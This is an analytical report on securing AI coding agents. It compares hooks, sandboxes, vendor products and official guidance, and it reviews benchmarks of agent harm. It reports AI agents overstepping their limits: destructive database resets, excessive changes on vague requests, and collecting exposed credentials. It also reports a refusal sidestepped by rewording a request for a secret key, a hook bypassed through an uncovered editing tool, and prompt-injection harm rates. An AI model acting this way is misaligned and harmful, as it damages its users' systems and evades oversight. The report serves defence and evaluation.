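| Hook | the kinds of tool call it covers | those calls | can flag it | can block it if it covers shell commands |
| Tool gateway | calls to MCP servers | those calls | misses it | misses it |
| Endpoint software | files, programs and connections on a developer's machine | whichever of these its rules cover | can flag it if it includes a scanner | can block it if a rule recognises the danger |
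| Sandbox | requests for files, processes and network access | anything outside its limits | misses it | blocks it if production is out of reach |
| Pipeline gate | the submitted change | merging or deployment | can block it | misses it |

Editor plug-ins give the earliest warning. AWS recommends scanning in the editor because the developer and the agent still have the full context of the change. But many agents work in a terminal or on a remote machine, and Arnica, which sells an alternative, argues that plug-ins don't suit agents that have no editor. A plug-in is also one more program with access to the developer's machine. Tanzer attributes the theft of almost 4,000 of GitHub's internal code repositories to a malicious editor extension.

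The shop's agent ran the reset in the shell, not through an MCP server, so the command would never have reached a tool gateway.

Some vendors put a similar filter between the developer's machine and the package registries. ReversingLabs found that a coding agent had added a malicious package to an open-source cryptocurrency trading project, in a change that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The package posed as a data validation tool and stole secrets. Scanning only the project's own code could easily miss the harmful code, which was in the package.

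Endor Labs sells a package firewall that blocks such downloads on developers' machines and in build systems. The company says it flags new malware campaigns in under ten minutes. The malicious Nx releases of August 2025 stayed online for more than five hours, so a firewall that recognised them that quickly would have protected most of the people who installed them. But buyers can't tell from a detection speed how many malicious packages the firewall misses.

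Endpoint software can watch several agents at once because it runs beside them on the developer's machine. Dan Arpino, a Snyk engineer, built a prototype called Snappy that scans changed files, records agents' commands and file access, and starts other agents to repair flaws. Claude refused when Arpino asked it to read the machine's environment settings. When Arpino rephrased the request to ask for a secret key, Claude tried to read the file, and Snappy blocked the attempt. One example can't establish a success rate, but it shows why a model's refusal is weaker protection than a limit outside the model.

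Snappy could also interfere with legitimate work. Arpino was testing a new scanner on deliberately vulnerable programs, and Snappy kept repairing them until Arpino turned off automatic fixes. The code alone did not show that the flaws were intentional. Snappy was still in development at the time of the talk, and Snyk had not promised to release it.

A pipeline gate checks the finished change. AWS recommends looking for exposed credentials first because that check uses the fewest resources, then scanning the code, its dependencies and any files that define servers or networks. A critical finding stops the build. The gate protects production only if every change has to pass through it. The agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform ran its clean-up command from a laptop, so a pipeline gate would not have checked it.

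### A hook attached to the wrong tool

Hooks can act before a command runs and work with an agent the vendor didn't build. This makes them the main way for an outside company to control an agent's actions without replacing its harness, but they are easy to set up incorrectly.

In October 2026, the programmer Markus Eisele described such a mistake in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*. He wanted an agent to change one web endpoint and its test in a small Java application, but not the configuration file. The agent ran in Bob Shell, an IBM harness. Before each tool call, Bob Shell compares the tool's name with a pattern in its settings. If they match, it runs the user's script, which can block the call by returning exit code 2.

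Eisele's script allowed edits only in two source folders. The agent made the requested changes, and the test passed. But when Eisele read the list of tool calls, he found that neither edit had gone through the script. The pattern matched only the `write_file` tool, and the agent had used `apply_diff`. Both edits were in permitted folders, so they did no harm, but the same gap would have let the agent change the configuration file.

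Eisele extended the pattern to four editing tools. On the next attempt, the script blocked an edit it should have allowed, because it looked for the details of the call in `input`, the field named in the documentation, and didn't find them there. Eisele then changed the script to accept several possible field names.

File paths caused another problem, because a symbolic link (a file name that points to a different file) in a permitted folder could lead to the configuration file. Eisele's script therefore finds the real destination before allowing or blocking an edit. Even the corrected hook doesn't cover shell commands, which an agent can also use to overwrite files.

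Eisele noticed the missing field name at once because it stopped the agent's work, but the incomplete pattern let every edit through, and the session looked like a success.

Suppose a share $c$ of an agent's dangerous calls reaches the hook, and the hook fails to block a share $m$ of those. Its overall miss rate is

$$1-c(1-m)$$

If a hook receives 70% of dangerous calls and blocks 95% of those, it misses about 34% overall. A tester who sends sample calls straight to the hook measures $m$ but not $c$. Eisele therefore recommends checking which tools the hook covers, what input it receives and which files have changed on disk. A sandbox avoids the coverage problem for files because the operating system applies the same limit whichever tool the agent uses.

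Snyk uses hooks both to scan code and to control actions. Its earlier design relied on a written rule telling the agent to scan its code, which the agent could ignore. In the design Tanzer now recommends, whenever the agent writes a file, a hook starts a background scan and saves any new findings. At the end of the session, another hook reads those findings and has the agent fix the flaws. The agent doesn't wait for each scan, and old flaws in the project don't take up space in its prompt. However, the agent may run the flawed code before the session ends. This is a serious problem if the agent has written a destructive script, but it matters little if the flaw becomes dangerous only after release.

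Snyk's hook runs before the tool call so that it can control the agent's actions. If an action has a known safe version, the hook can change the call, for example by replacing a secret with asterisks. If the decision depends on context, the hook asks the user. Tanzer's examples of such cases include a destructive shell command and access to a folder outside the agreed scope. Asking the user brings back the problem of people approving prompts without reading them, and Tanzer acknowledges that prompts are little use when nobody is at the keyboard.

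In its launch announcement, Snyk said that Evo blocks destructive actions before they execute. At the conference where Snyk promoted the launch, Tanzer said the policies that control these actions were in open preview, meaning customers could try them before they were finished. Action control was therefore the least mature part of the product.

### Separate products and built-in controls

| Seller | What agents use | What agents do | What agents generate |
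|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | finds and assesses MCP servers and skills | rules on tool calls, in preview at launch | background scans and repairs |
| Cycode | finds AI tools and MCP servers, applies policies to them | monitors agents and blocks secrets in prompts | code scanners, agents that rank and fix findings |
| Endor Labs | lists models, tools and MCP servers | blocks malicious downloads | scans of code and dependencies |
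| Semgrep | scans dependencies and blocks malware | no check on shell commands in Guardian | Guardian scans each file the agent writes |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | settings for MCP servers and skills | sandboxes, permission rules, approval classifiers | separate code-scanning products |
| AWS | private package registries, lists of approved servers | limits on accounts and live services | scans in the editor and pipeline |

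Semgrep sells its products under a different name, "Agentic AppSec Platform" (AppSec is short for application security), and emphasises finding and fixing vulnerabilities as fast as agents write code (Semgrep, 2026).

Cycode says its guardrails work in the editor, the command line and AI coding tools, where they block risky patterns and stop secrets from leaking through prompts. Their stated purpose is to keep unsafe output out of the codebase, which is narrower than the word "guardrails" might suggest. They could keep a key from leaking, but a buyer would have to ask whether they would also stop a valid command to delete a database.

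Agent makers have a technical advantage because they control the harness and can check every tool call before it runs. They can also build the operating system's limits into the product. But their controls mainly cover their own agents, and many developers use more than one AI coding tool. An outside product can apply one policy to all of those tools.

But the outside vendor depends on the hooks each agent maker provides, and a rule could miss a new editing tool, as Eisele's rule missed `apply_diff`. Snappy watches the files directly because Arpino found it so frustrating to maintain a separate integration for each agent.

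Snyk also argues that companies need an independent check on AI agents. AWS recommends reviewing code with a different model where practical, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. That is a technical reason for some independence, but the second model doesn't have to come from a different company. Snyk has an interest in companies believing that the check does.

Cloud providers control the accounts and services that an agent might damage, so their limits can still restrict the agent when every check on the developer's machine has failed. AWS advises customers to give each MCP server its own credential with limited permissions instead of the developer's, and warns against a Kiro setting that approves every tool call automatically. A company can follow this advice without buying an agentic development security product.

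AWS also separates controls that give the same result every time from those that rely on a model's judgement, such as written instructions to the agent. These instructions make secure code more likely but don't guarantee it, so AWS pairs them with fixed checks that can stop a release. Few vendors specify in their announcements which kind each of their controls is. "Guardrail" can mean either a line in a prompt or a block that the agent can't get around.

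The vendors' performance figures are hard to use. Cycode advertises a code scanner with 94% fewer false positives, but doesn't name the scanner it used for comparison. A 94% reduction leaves 60 false alarms if the old tool produced 1,000, and 6,000 if it produced 100,000. Stiefel reports that Endor Labs found two to three times as many true flaws as leading AI models and older scanners, but he doesn't give the number of false alarms. Tanzer said false positives were not zero and recalled about one unwarranted finding in a month of personal use. This doesn't give a false-positive rate, because nobody counted the harmless actions.

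News coverage can also overstate figures. SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026) describes as critical all the MCP server findings that Snyk had rated either high or critical.

In July, Forrester reported that doubts about trust, value and pricing were limiting the adoption of AI in application security. In May, it had warned that OpenAI's Daybreak would raise the unit cost of security work, because customers pay for the text the models process and groups of agents process a lot of it. Permission rules and narrower database accounts have no such running cost, though somebody has to set them up.

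### What official guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance on AI agents in general, not only coding agents. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) lists the authors as ASD's ACSC in Australia, CISA and the NSA in the United States, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance itself, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

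Privilege comes first in that list, and the main advice is not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems (CISA, 2026). The agencies would ideally limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. They also recommend starting small and expanding gradually.

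The agencies' advice is more cautious than much of the vendors'. Tanzer's talk starts with how to trust an agent that works unattended, and Snyk presents its product as a way to avoid choosing between blocking agents and letting them run unseen. The agencies would first ask whether the agent should have the access. The shop's repair fits their advice if the agent can reach only the project and a scratch database, but it no longer counts as low-risk if there is a production token on the same machine, however small the code change.

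The agencies and Forrester also differ on human approval. Forrester's list includes quality gates enforced "by autonomous agents rather than manual review", while the agencies want people to approve high-impact actions, as Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports. AWS falls between them. It would rely on automated checks for many low-risk changes and keep human review for security-sensitive ones, because reviewers who are sent everything start approving by reflex. Human approval also needs to be backed by credentials that limit what the agent can do, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved.

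Other recommendations match particular products. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the guidance calls for checking third-party components and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A product that inventories MCP servers could help with checking components, but it would not replace red-teaming, because a list of installed components doesn't show what an agent will do with them.

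OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Besides the "Rogue Agents" entry, it includes tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and weaknesses in the agent supply chain. Forrester's April post and Cycode's announcements refer to OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models. The two lists overlap, but a scanner that checks a customer-facing chatbot for prompt injection doesn't control the agent that wrote the chatbot. Buyers who see "OWASP Top 10" in a product description need to check which list it refers to.

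In August 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, proposed extending its catalogue of security controls with "overlays", which select and adapt controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Overlays help organisations choose controls but don't certify that a product works. In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information on securing agents.

### Is it application security under a new name?

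The strongest evidence for the sceptical view is that many of the sellers were already in the older market. Six months before Forrester's post, *Gartner Magic Quadrant for Application Security Testing* (Gross, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 vendors, including Snyk, Cycode, Semgrep and Apiiro. Gartner, a rival research firm, listed AI among the forces expanding the scope of that market.

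Gartner later adopted its own term, publishing a report on "agentic application security testing" in June 2026, according to *Endor Labs Named a Representative Vendor in the 2026 Gartner® Innovation Insight* (Stiefel, 2026). That name still emphasizes testing applications. New categories benefit both research firms, which sell reports about them, and vendors, which can present a familiar product as part of a new market.

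The national agencies also want organisations to treat agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity rather than as a separate discipline, according to Digital Watch. In July, ASD's ACSC (2026) repeated that AI-specific measures should complement established practice, not replace it.

One reason for a new category is that code scanners can't prevent some harm, such as the shop's reset. A scanner looks for flaws such as SQL injection but can't stop a shell command as a hook can, so a company that has only a scanner lacks that protection. Agents also choose which packages to install and which servers to call, so some of the risk arises before anyone reviews the finished change.

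Some large customers make a similar argument. *The Agentic SDLC*, from the American insurer GEICO, argues that most of the company's software security practice has to change because agents now choose dependencies, run build steps and push changes faster than people can review them. Yet several of the figures it cites concern insecure code and vulnerable dependencies, which older tools already look for. By 3 December, Smith (2026) was advising heads of security to manage what coding agents can access and to keep someone accountable for them, in *Autonomous AI coding agents demand a new security strategy*.

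Operating systems have long limited which files a program can change, and companies have long used firewalls and restricted accounts to control what programs can do. Application security vendors now sell such controls to software teams, for programs that choose their own commands. Checking whether a command fits the user's request is newer still, and the evidence for that part is the weakest.

The term "agentic development security" partly relabels existing products and partly describes protection they lack. The mix varies by vendor. A buyer can check by asking for a demonstration in which an agent with a valid credential tries to delete a test database, first through a tool the product covers and then through the shell.

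### What an analyst ranking measures

Forrester's landscape is closer to a directory than its Wave is. According to ReversingLabs, Forrester asked each of the 35 vendors to select the main reasons clients chose it, so the report records how vendors see their own strengths. Inclusion doesn't mean that Forrester tested the product.

A Wave compares fewer vendors in more depth and sorts them into groups such as Leaders, Strong Performers and Contenders. For its 2025 Wave on static analysis, Forrester drew on a vendor questionnaire, briefings, demonstrations and reference customers. These sources can help a company choose between 35 sellers by showing whether a product has a feature, how well it fits into developers' work and whether some existing customers like it.

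The method favours evidence that vendors can prepare. A vendor knows how to make its own demonstration work, and its reference customers are unlikely to have cancelled. In an earlier Wave, on tools that check software dependencies, Forrester (2024) itself called the evaluation "a starting point only". According to the notice that vendors print with its agentic development security reports, Forrester doesn't advise anyone to select products based on its ratings.

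Vendors give the rankings more weight than that. Endor Labs advertises its Leader status in a banner above *Introducing Continuous Agentic Pentesting*, which describes a different function. Endor Labs also announced that it is a Challenger in Gartner's 2026 ranking for application security testing. The two results are compatible because the firms judge different markets by different criteria, but they show that a vendor's rank depends partly on how an analyst defines the category.

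The boundary also affects which alternatives a buyer sees, because Forrester covers the agents themselves in a separate market, agentic development platforms. A customer who reads only the ranking of security tools may not learn that an agent already includes a sandbox that does some of the same work. Forrester's *Launching The Agentic Development Platforms Vendor Landscape, Q3 2026* warns that "polished demos are not enough" and recommends pilots with the buyer's own tools, advice that also suits security products.

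A pilot still might not show that a product prevents harm. Let $h_0$ be the probability that a session causes serious harm without the product, and $h_1$ the probability with it. The share of harm the product prevents is $1-h_1/h_0$. To estimate it, a company could randomly assign sessions to run with or without the product. For rare events, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

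$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(h_0+h_1)}{(h_0-h_1)^2}$$

Suppose one session in 10,000 causes serious harm and a product prevents half of it. A trial would need about 470,000 sessions with the product and another 470,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A customer with 200 developers who each run ten sessions a day would need more than a year to collect that many, and would have dozens of serious incidents in that time. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but any rate that low would require a similarly large number of sessions. When incidents are this rare, satisfied reference customers may simply not have had one yet.

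Researchers can get an answer much faster by staging the dangerous actions themselves and counting how many each control stops.

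## What tests of containment have found

A company that limits its coding agents needs to know how much harm the limits prevent and how much useful work is lost. The most detailed study of agents under enforced limits, published in August 2026, measures only the lost work.

### Working under enforced limits

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, gave 12 agents the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Each agent paired one model with one harness, and did every task three times at each of three levels:

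- Open: the agent had administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and a writable file system.
- Ordinary user: it lost the administrator rights.
- Strict: it could also write only to a few working folders, and could reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains and its own model provider.

Linux enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit when it got an ordinary error, such as a refused connection.

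Before each run, the researchers used probes to attempt the forbidden operations, try known ways around the limits and confirm that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, they discarded the run and started again. The probes show that the limits worked at the start of a run, but not whether an agent later found a way past them.

At the strict level, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least (7.1 percentage points), but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most (18.3 points), and its cost rose by 21.4%.

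Some of that loss was unavoidable because the strict limits made seven tasks impossible. One of them required a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the list of allowed domains. The table covers the other 82 tasks.

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
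| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the drop came from removing administrator rights. The strict level's added restrictions together accounted for another 1.8 points, which is probably closer to the drop a company would see if its agents already run as ordinary users.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict limits. It did for 50 tasks, and success on those barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could run a similar check by replaying its usual build steps inside a planned sandbox before any agent uses it.

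Davidovich and colleagues counted refused operations but didn't score compliance with the policy. Of the 2,051 strict runs with complete records, 675 had at least one refused operation. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused requests. The agents didn't know the rules, so these attempts show persistence rather than misconduct. In 200 runs that the researchers read closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. Such persistence is useful when the obstacle is a missing compiler, but at PocketOS it led to a deleted database.

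The researchers say they measured the downsides of the limits, not their effectiveness as security. The strict level leaves files readable, so an agent could still open a forgotten production token. Its list of permitted domains also includes every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can store files, so someone could send a stolen key to a permitted address.

### What agents do when nothing stops them

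Other benchmarks remove the controls and record what agents choose to do. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic project folders. (The test of the CAPER approval system used 682 of these tasks.) A container protected everything outside it, but the models could destroy anything inside.

| Source of the danger | Tasks | Example | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
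| Hostile instructions in the project's files | 289 | a malicious build file | 70.1% |
| A risky shortcut, with no attacker | 186 | resetting a whole database instead of making a targeted change | 68.3% |
| A warning that the agent has to notice | 241 | a README note that makes the requested step unsafe | 82.5% |

The harm rate leaves out runs in which the model failed at the task or refused without good reason. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 84.7%. Opus 4.6's rate was higher on the shortcut tasks (60.2%) than on those with hostile instructions (43.7%), and a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have lowered its rate on the shortcut tasks.

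The absolute rates are less certain than the pattern. Fixed rules searched each run for forbidden commands and harmful changes. A judge model could then add violations but not remove them, so any false alarms from the rules stayed in the results. After Wu and colleagues corrected false positives in the scoring for the CAPER test, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks, compared with 79.6% in the original study. Part of the gap arises because the original rate excludes the 13.8% of runs that ended in failure or needless refusal. Including them lowers that rate to about 69%. The corrected scoring, the smaller set of tasks and chance could account for the rest of the gap.

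Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vague requests in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. (Ji had also led the April test of Claude Code's auto mode.) They wrote 32 versions of the request for each of 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. Five pairings of agent and model ran all 2,208 requests with permission prompts turned off. A program compared the system before and after each run, so no model had to judge whether the agent had overstepped.

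Agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they needed to, in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which covers only the runs in which the agent acted at all. If $a$ is the share of runs in which an agent acts and $v$ the share of those in which it oversteps, the overall rate is

$$r = a \times v$$

DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode harness acted in 83% of runs and overstepped in 55.8% of those, or 46.3% of all runs. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 overstepped at the same rate when it acted, but it acted in only 48.4% of runs, so it overstepped in 27.0% of all runs. It asked the user a question in 44.5% of runs, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-V4. Because it acted less, Claude Code also finished less work, completing 21.4% of tasks safely compared with 36.8% for DeepSeek-V4.

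Unclear targets reduced safety the most. When the request named one specific object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the description fitted several objects. The possible consequences barely affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones.

These results depend on the harness as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier. Rashidi notes a similar pattern in the study of overeager agents, where the OpenHands harness, which asks before continuing, had much lower rates of overeager behavior than Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI.

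The wording of a test's prompt also affects the result. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. The agent never overstepped its authority when the prompt included this statement, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios when it was left out. The reported significance level implies about 13 of 76 pairs, so the sample is small, though the direction of the effect is clear. Users should therefore state the limits, but a benchmark that always states them will make agents look safer than they are with ordinary requests.

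### Whether an agent can choose its own permissions

If a model could work out which permissions a task needs, the harness could grant only those. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this on 120 terminal tasks in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*. For each task, the model read the request, inspected the environment and listed the files that an agent may read, change or run. People had reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Automated tests then checked whether an agent could finish the task with the permissions the model listed, and whether an attack succeeded.

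Leading models both left out files that the work required and granted access to sensitive files that it didn't. With more reasoning time, each model erred more consistently in its own direction, making its access lists either too permissive or too restrictive.

Yan and colleagues improved the lists by having the model make them in two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then reviews each entry and removes those it can't justify. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model. The method resembles Aletheia, which tests each permission by rerunning the task without it, but takes less computation.

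Agents that already hold several permissions also choose poorly among them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool over 30% of the time. Training is one possible remedy. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a reward that accounts for excess access as well as task success.

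For the online shop, the evidence favours a list that a person or a fixed rule has checked. A model might give the agent access to the whole configuration file because the migration tool reads it, and that access would include the production token.

### How much harm a control prevents

Researchers have to run the same agent with and without a control to separate the control's effect from the agent's choices, as in the CAPER study. On SABER tasks, CAPER prevented about two-thirds of the harm. A rule-based checker called CARE prevented about a quarter, cutting the harm rate from 19.7% to 15.0%.

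YoloFS shows an agent its own file changes and lets it undo them. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval at all, a difference that may be due to chance. Undoing file changes doesn't help once an agent has sent out a credential, because the agent can't recall it. On the YoloFS-Ext benchmark, harm occurred in 35.3% of tasks with YoloFS, far more than with CAPER.

| Study | Limits on the agent | What the result measures |
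|---|---|---|
| Davidovich and colleagues | network, files and privileges | useful work lost |
| Hu and colleagues | none inside the project | harmful choices |
| Ji and colleagues, on vague requests | no approval step | wrong or excessive actions |
| Yan and colleagues | the model's own list of permissions | whether a model can set suitable limits |
| Wu and colleagues, on CAPER | several approval systems, or none | harm prevented and harmless work blocked |

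*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that nobody has tested runtime policy checks in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands. The CAPER study is at least a partial exception, since SABER's projects contain such documentation. But no study has yet tested how network and file limits affect harm as thoroughly as Davidovich and colleagues tested the downsides of those limits.

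### What company surveys can show

Benchmarks use invented projects, so evidence from real companies would be valuable. The most widely reported survey comes from Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools (its name is unrelated to the term for the program around a model). According to *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (Harness, 2026), 87% of organisations had an agent-related security event within 12 months.

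In July, the research firm Sapio surveyed 700 technology professionals for Harness (2026). The survey covered only companies that had at least 1,000 employees and 100 developers and already had agents in production or trials. The questions were about agents that these companies build and run, including customer-facing ones, so the answers don't describe coding agents specifically. *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* (Kelly, 2026) reports the finding as 87% of "engineering teams", which is broader than the sample supports.

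"Security event" also covers a wide range of severity. Harness lists seven worst consequences of an agent incident, which together account for 87% of respondents. For 14% of respondents, the worst consequence was internal clean-up, and for 13% it was a minor loss of engineering hours. If the 87% are the same organisations that reported a security event, nearly a third of those affected suffered nothing worse. But another 14% of respondents reported exposure of customer data.

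A high share of companies with an incident can go with a very low risk per session. Suppose a company has 100 developers who each run ten agent sessions a day for 250 days, or 250,000 sessions a year. If each session has the same independent probability $h$ of causing an event, the chance of at least one in the year is

$$1-(1-h)^{250{,}000}$$

This reaches 87% when $h$ is about one in 120,000. The session numbers are invented, but almost any rate per session will produce an alarming share among large companies.

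Other surveys have produced very different figures. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reported that nearly half of organisations had experienced an agent-related security incident. In June, Economist Enterprise (2026) reported that 98% had experienced a disruptive agent-related incident. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the April survey, and the data security company Rubrik supported the June one. Differences in questions and samples are a more likely explanation for the range than a real risk that doubled in two months and then fell by July.

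Self-reports are more informative about what companies believe and have installed. Three-quarters of Harness's respondents called their agents secure from end to end, but 88% of that group had an event, about the same share as among the other respondents, so confidence was a poor guide to safety. Although 76% thought they could disable a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, only 33% had an instant off switch in production. Others may have had a slower control that still met the 15-minute limit, which a company can check by timing a drill.

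### Commercial products in use

The Harness survey also found that 23% of organisations had a dedicated security layer for AI agents in live use. Harness doesn't compare their incident rate with that of the other organisations, and such a comparison could mislead. A company might buy such a product because it had an incident, or report more incidents because the product detects them.

Independent researchers have tested parts of commercial products, including Semgrep's code scanner, Cisco's skill scanner and Claude Code's auto mode. But those tests, the vendors' own figures and the analyst rankings don't show whether companies that adopt an agentic development security product suffer less harm from their agents. The case for these products therefore rests on how their controls work and on tests of similar controls.

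### Stronger models

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models make safer choices. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed fewer SABER tasks than the older DeepSeek-V3 but caused harm more often, possibly because a more capable agent gets far enough to break something. But under the corrected scoring, the newer GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm less than half as often as DeepSeek-V3.2. The study of vague requests used mostly small models, such as Haiku 4.5, so its rates may not apply to the best agents of late 2026.

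Containment depends on what an agent is able to break as well as what it chooses to do. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and some extra starting access, and they faced no active defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful model in *Permission Denied* when it had no limits, had never compromised this network.

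Results on how much limits hinder an agent's work may carry over to stronger models, since a stronger agent should find more legitimate workarounds. Results on how well limits hold are less likely to carry over, because the next model may exploit a flaw in a sandbox that held against the last one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that one protection doesn't weaken as models improve, because no agent can misuse a credential that nobody issued. This is true if the credential doesn't exist, but a capable agent may find one that exists elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they collected exposed credentials on their way into Hugging Face.

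### A fair trial of a product

A trial could start with staged tasks and then move to real teams. In the staged part, the same agents would do the same tasks under three conditions: with their makers' recommended protections, with the product added to those protections, and with narrower credentials instead of the product. The first condition includes the recommended protections because comparing the product with an unprotected agent would credit the vendor with preventing harm that a free sandbox could have prevented. The third would test whether buyers could get the same benefit by narrowing credentials instead of buying the product.

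Each dangerous task needs a matching harmless version, as in the CAPER study. For the online shop, both versions would contain the same request and migration tool, but the configuration file would point to a copy of production in the dangerous version and to the scratch database in the harmless one. A product that blocks every reset would pass the dangerous version and fail the harmless one. The set should include insecure code, overeager actions and prompt injections. Some dangerous actions should go through a tool the product covers and others through the shell, to reveal gaps like the one in Eisele's hook.

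For every run, the testers should record what the agent attempted, what the product blocked and what state the test systems ended in. If the agent never attempts the reset, the database's survival isn't evidence that the product works. If the product blocks the reset but the agent then empties the tables another way, the block didn't prevent the harm. Cogent's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* similarly tests five models on bug fixes and separately measures how willing a model is to cheat, how capable it is of cheating, how much cheating a policy stops and how much the policy hinders honest work.

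| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | the fall in the share of dangerous tasks that end in harm, judged from the test systems and not from the product's alerts |
| Work blocked | harmless twins that the product blocks, and harmless tasks that the agent fails to finish |
| Delay | extra time per task, including time spent waiting for a person |
| Cost | licence, model use, set-up and staff time per completed task |

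*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also proposes measuring the burden a control places on users, whether it works with a company's existing login and access systems, and whether it keeps a record for later investigation.

In the CAPER study, a typical approval took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second for each command it allowed. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 commands would spend about 12 minutes waiting. The approval model cost only about two cents per task.

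A trial needs far fewer sessions if testers set up the dangerous situations deliberately. If 20% of dangerous tasks end in harm without the product and 10% with it, the formula that gave 470,000 sessions for rare incidents gives about 235 tasks in each group. The result would show how well the product handles those tasks, but a company couldn't predict its number of incidents from that alone, because the number also depends on how often the dangers arise in its own work.

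The second part would measure the product in daily use. Matched teams could be randomly assigned to start with or without it and swap after a few weeks, so that each team serves as its own comparison. Serious incidents would be too rare to count, but the company could measure delay, cost, blocked work and how many developers turned the product off. Before each period, testers should run probes like those in *Permission Denied* to confirm that the product is blocking what it should. The vendor shouldn't see the staged tasks in advance, and the testers should repeat them whenever the agent gets a new model.
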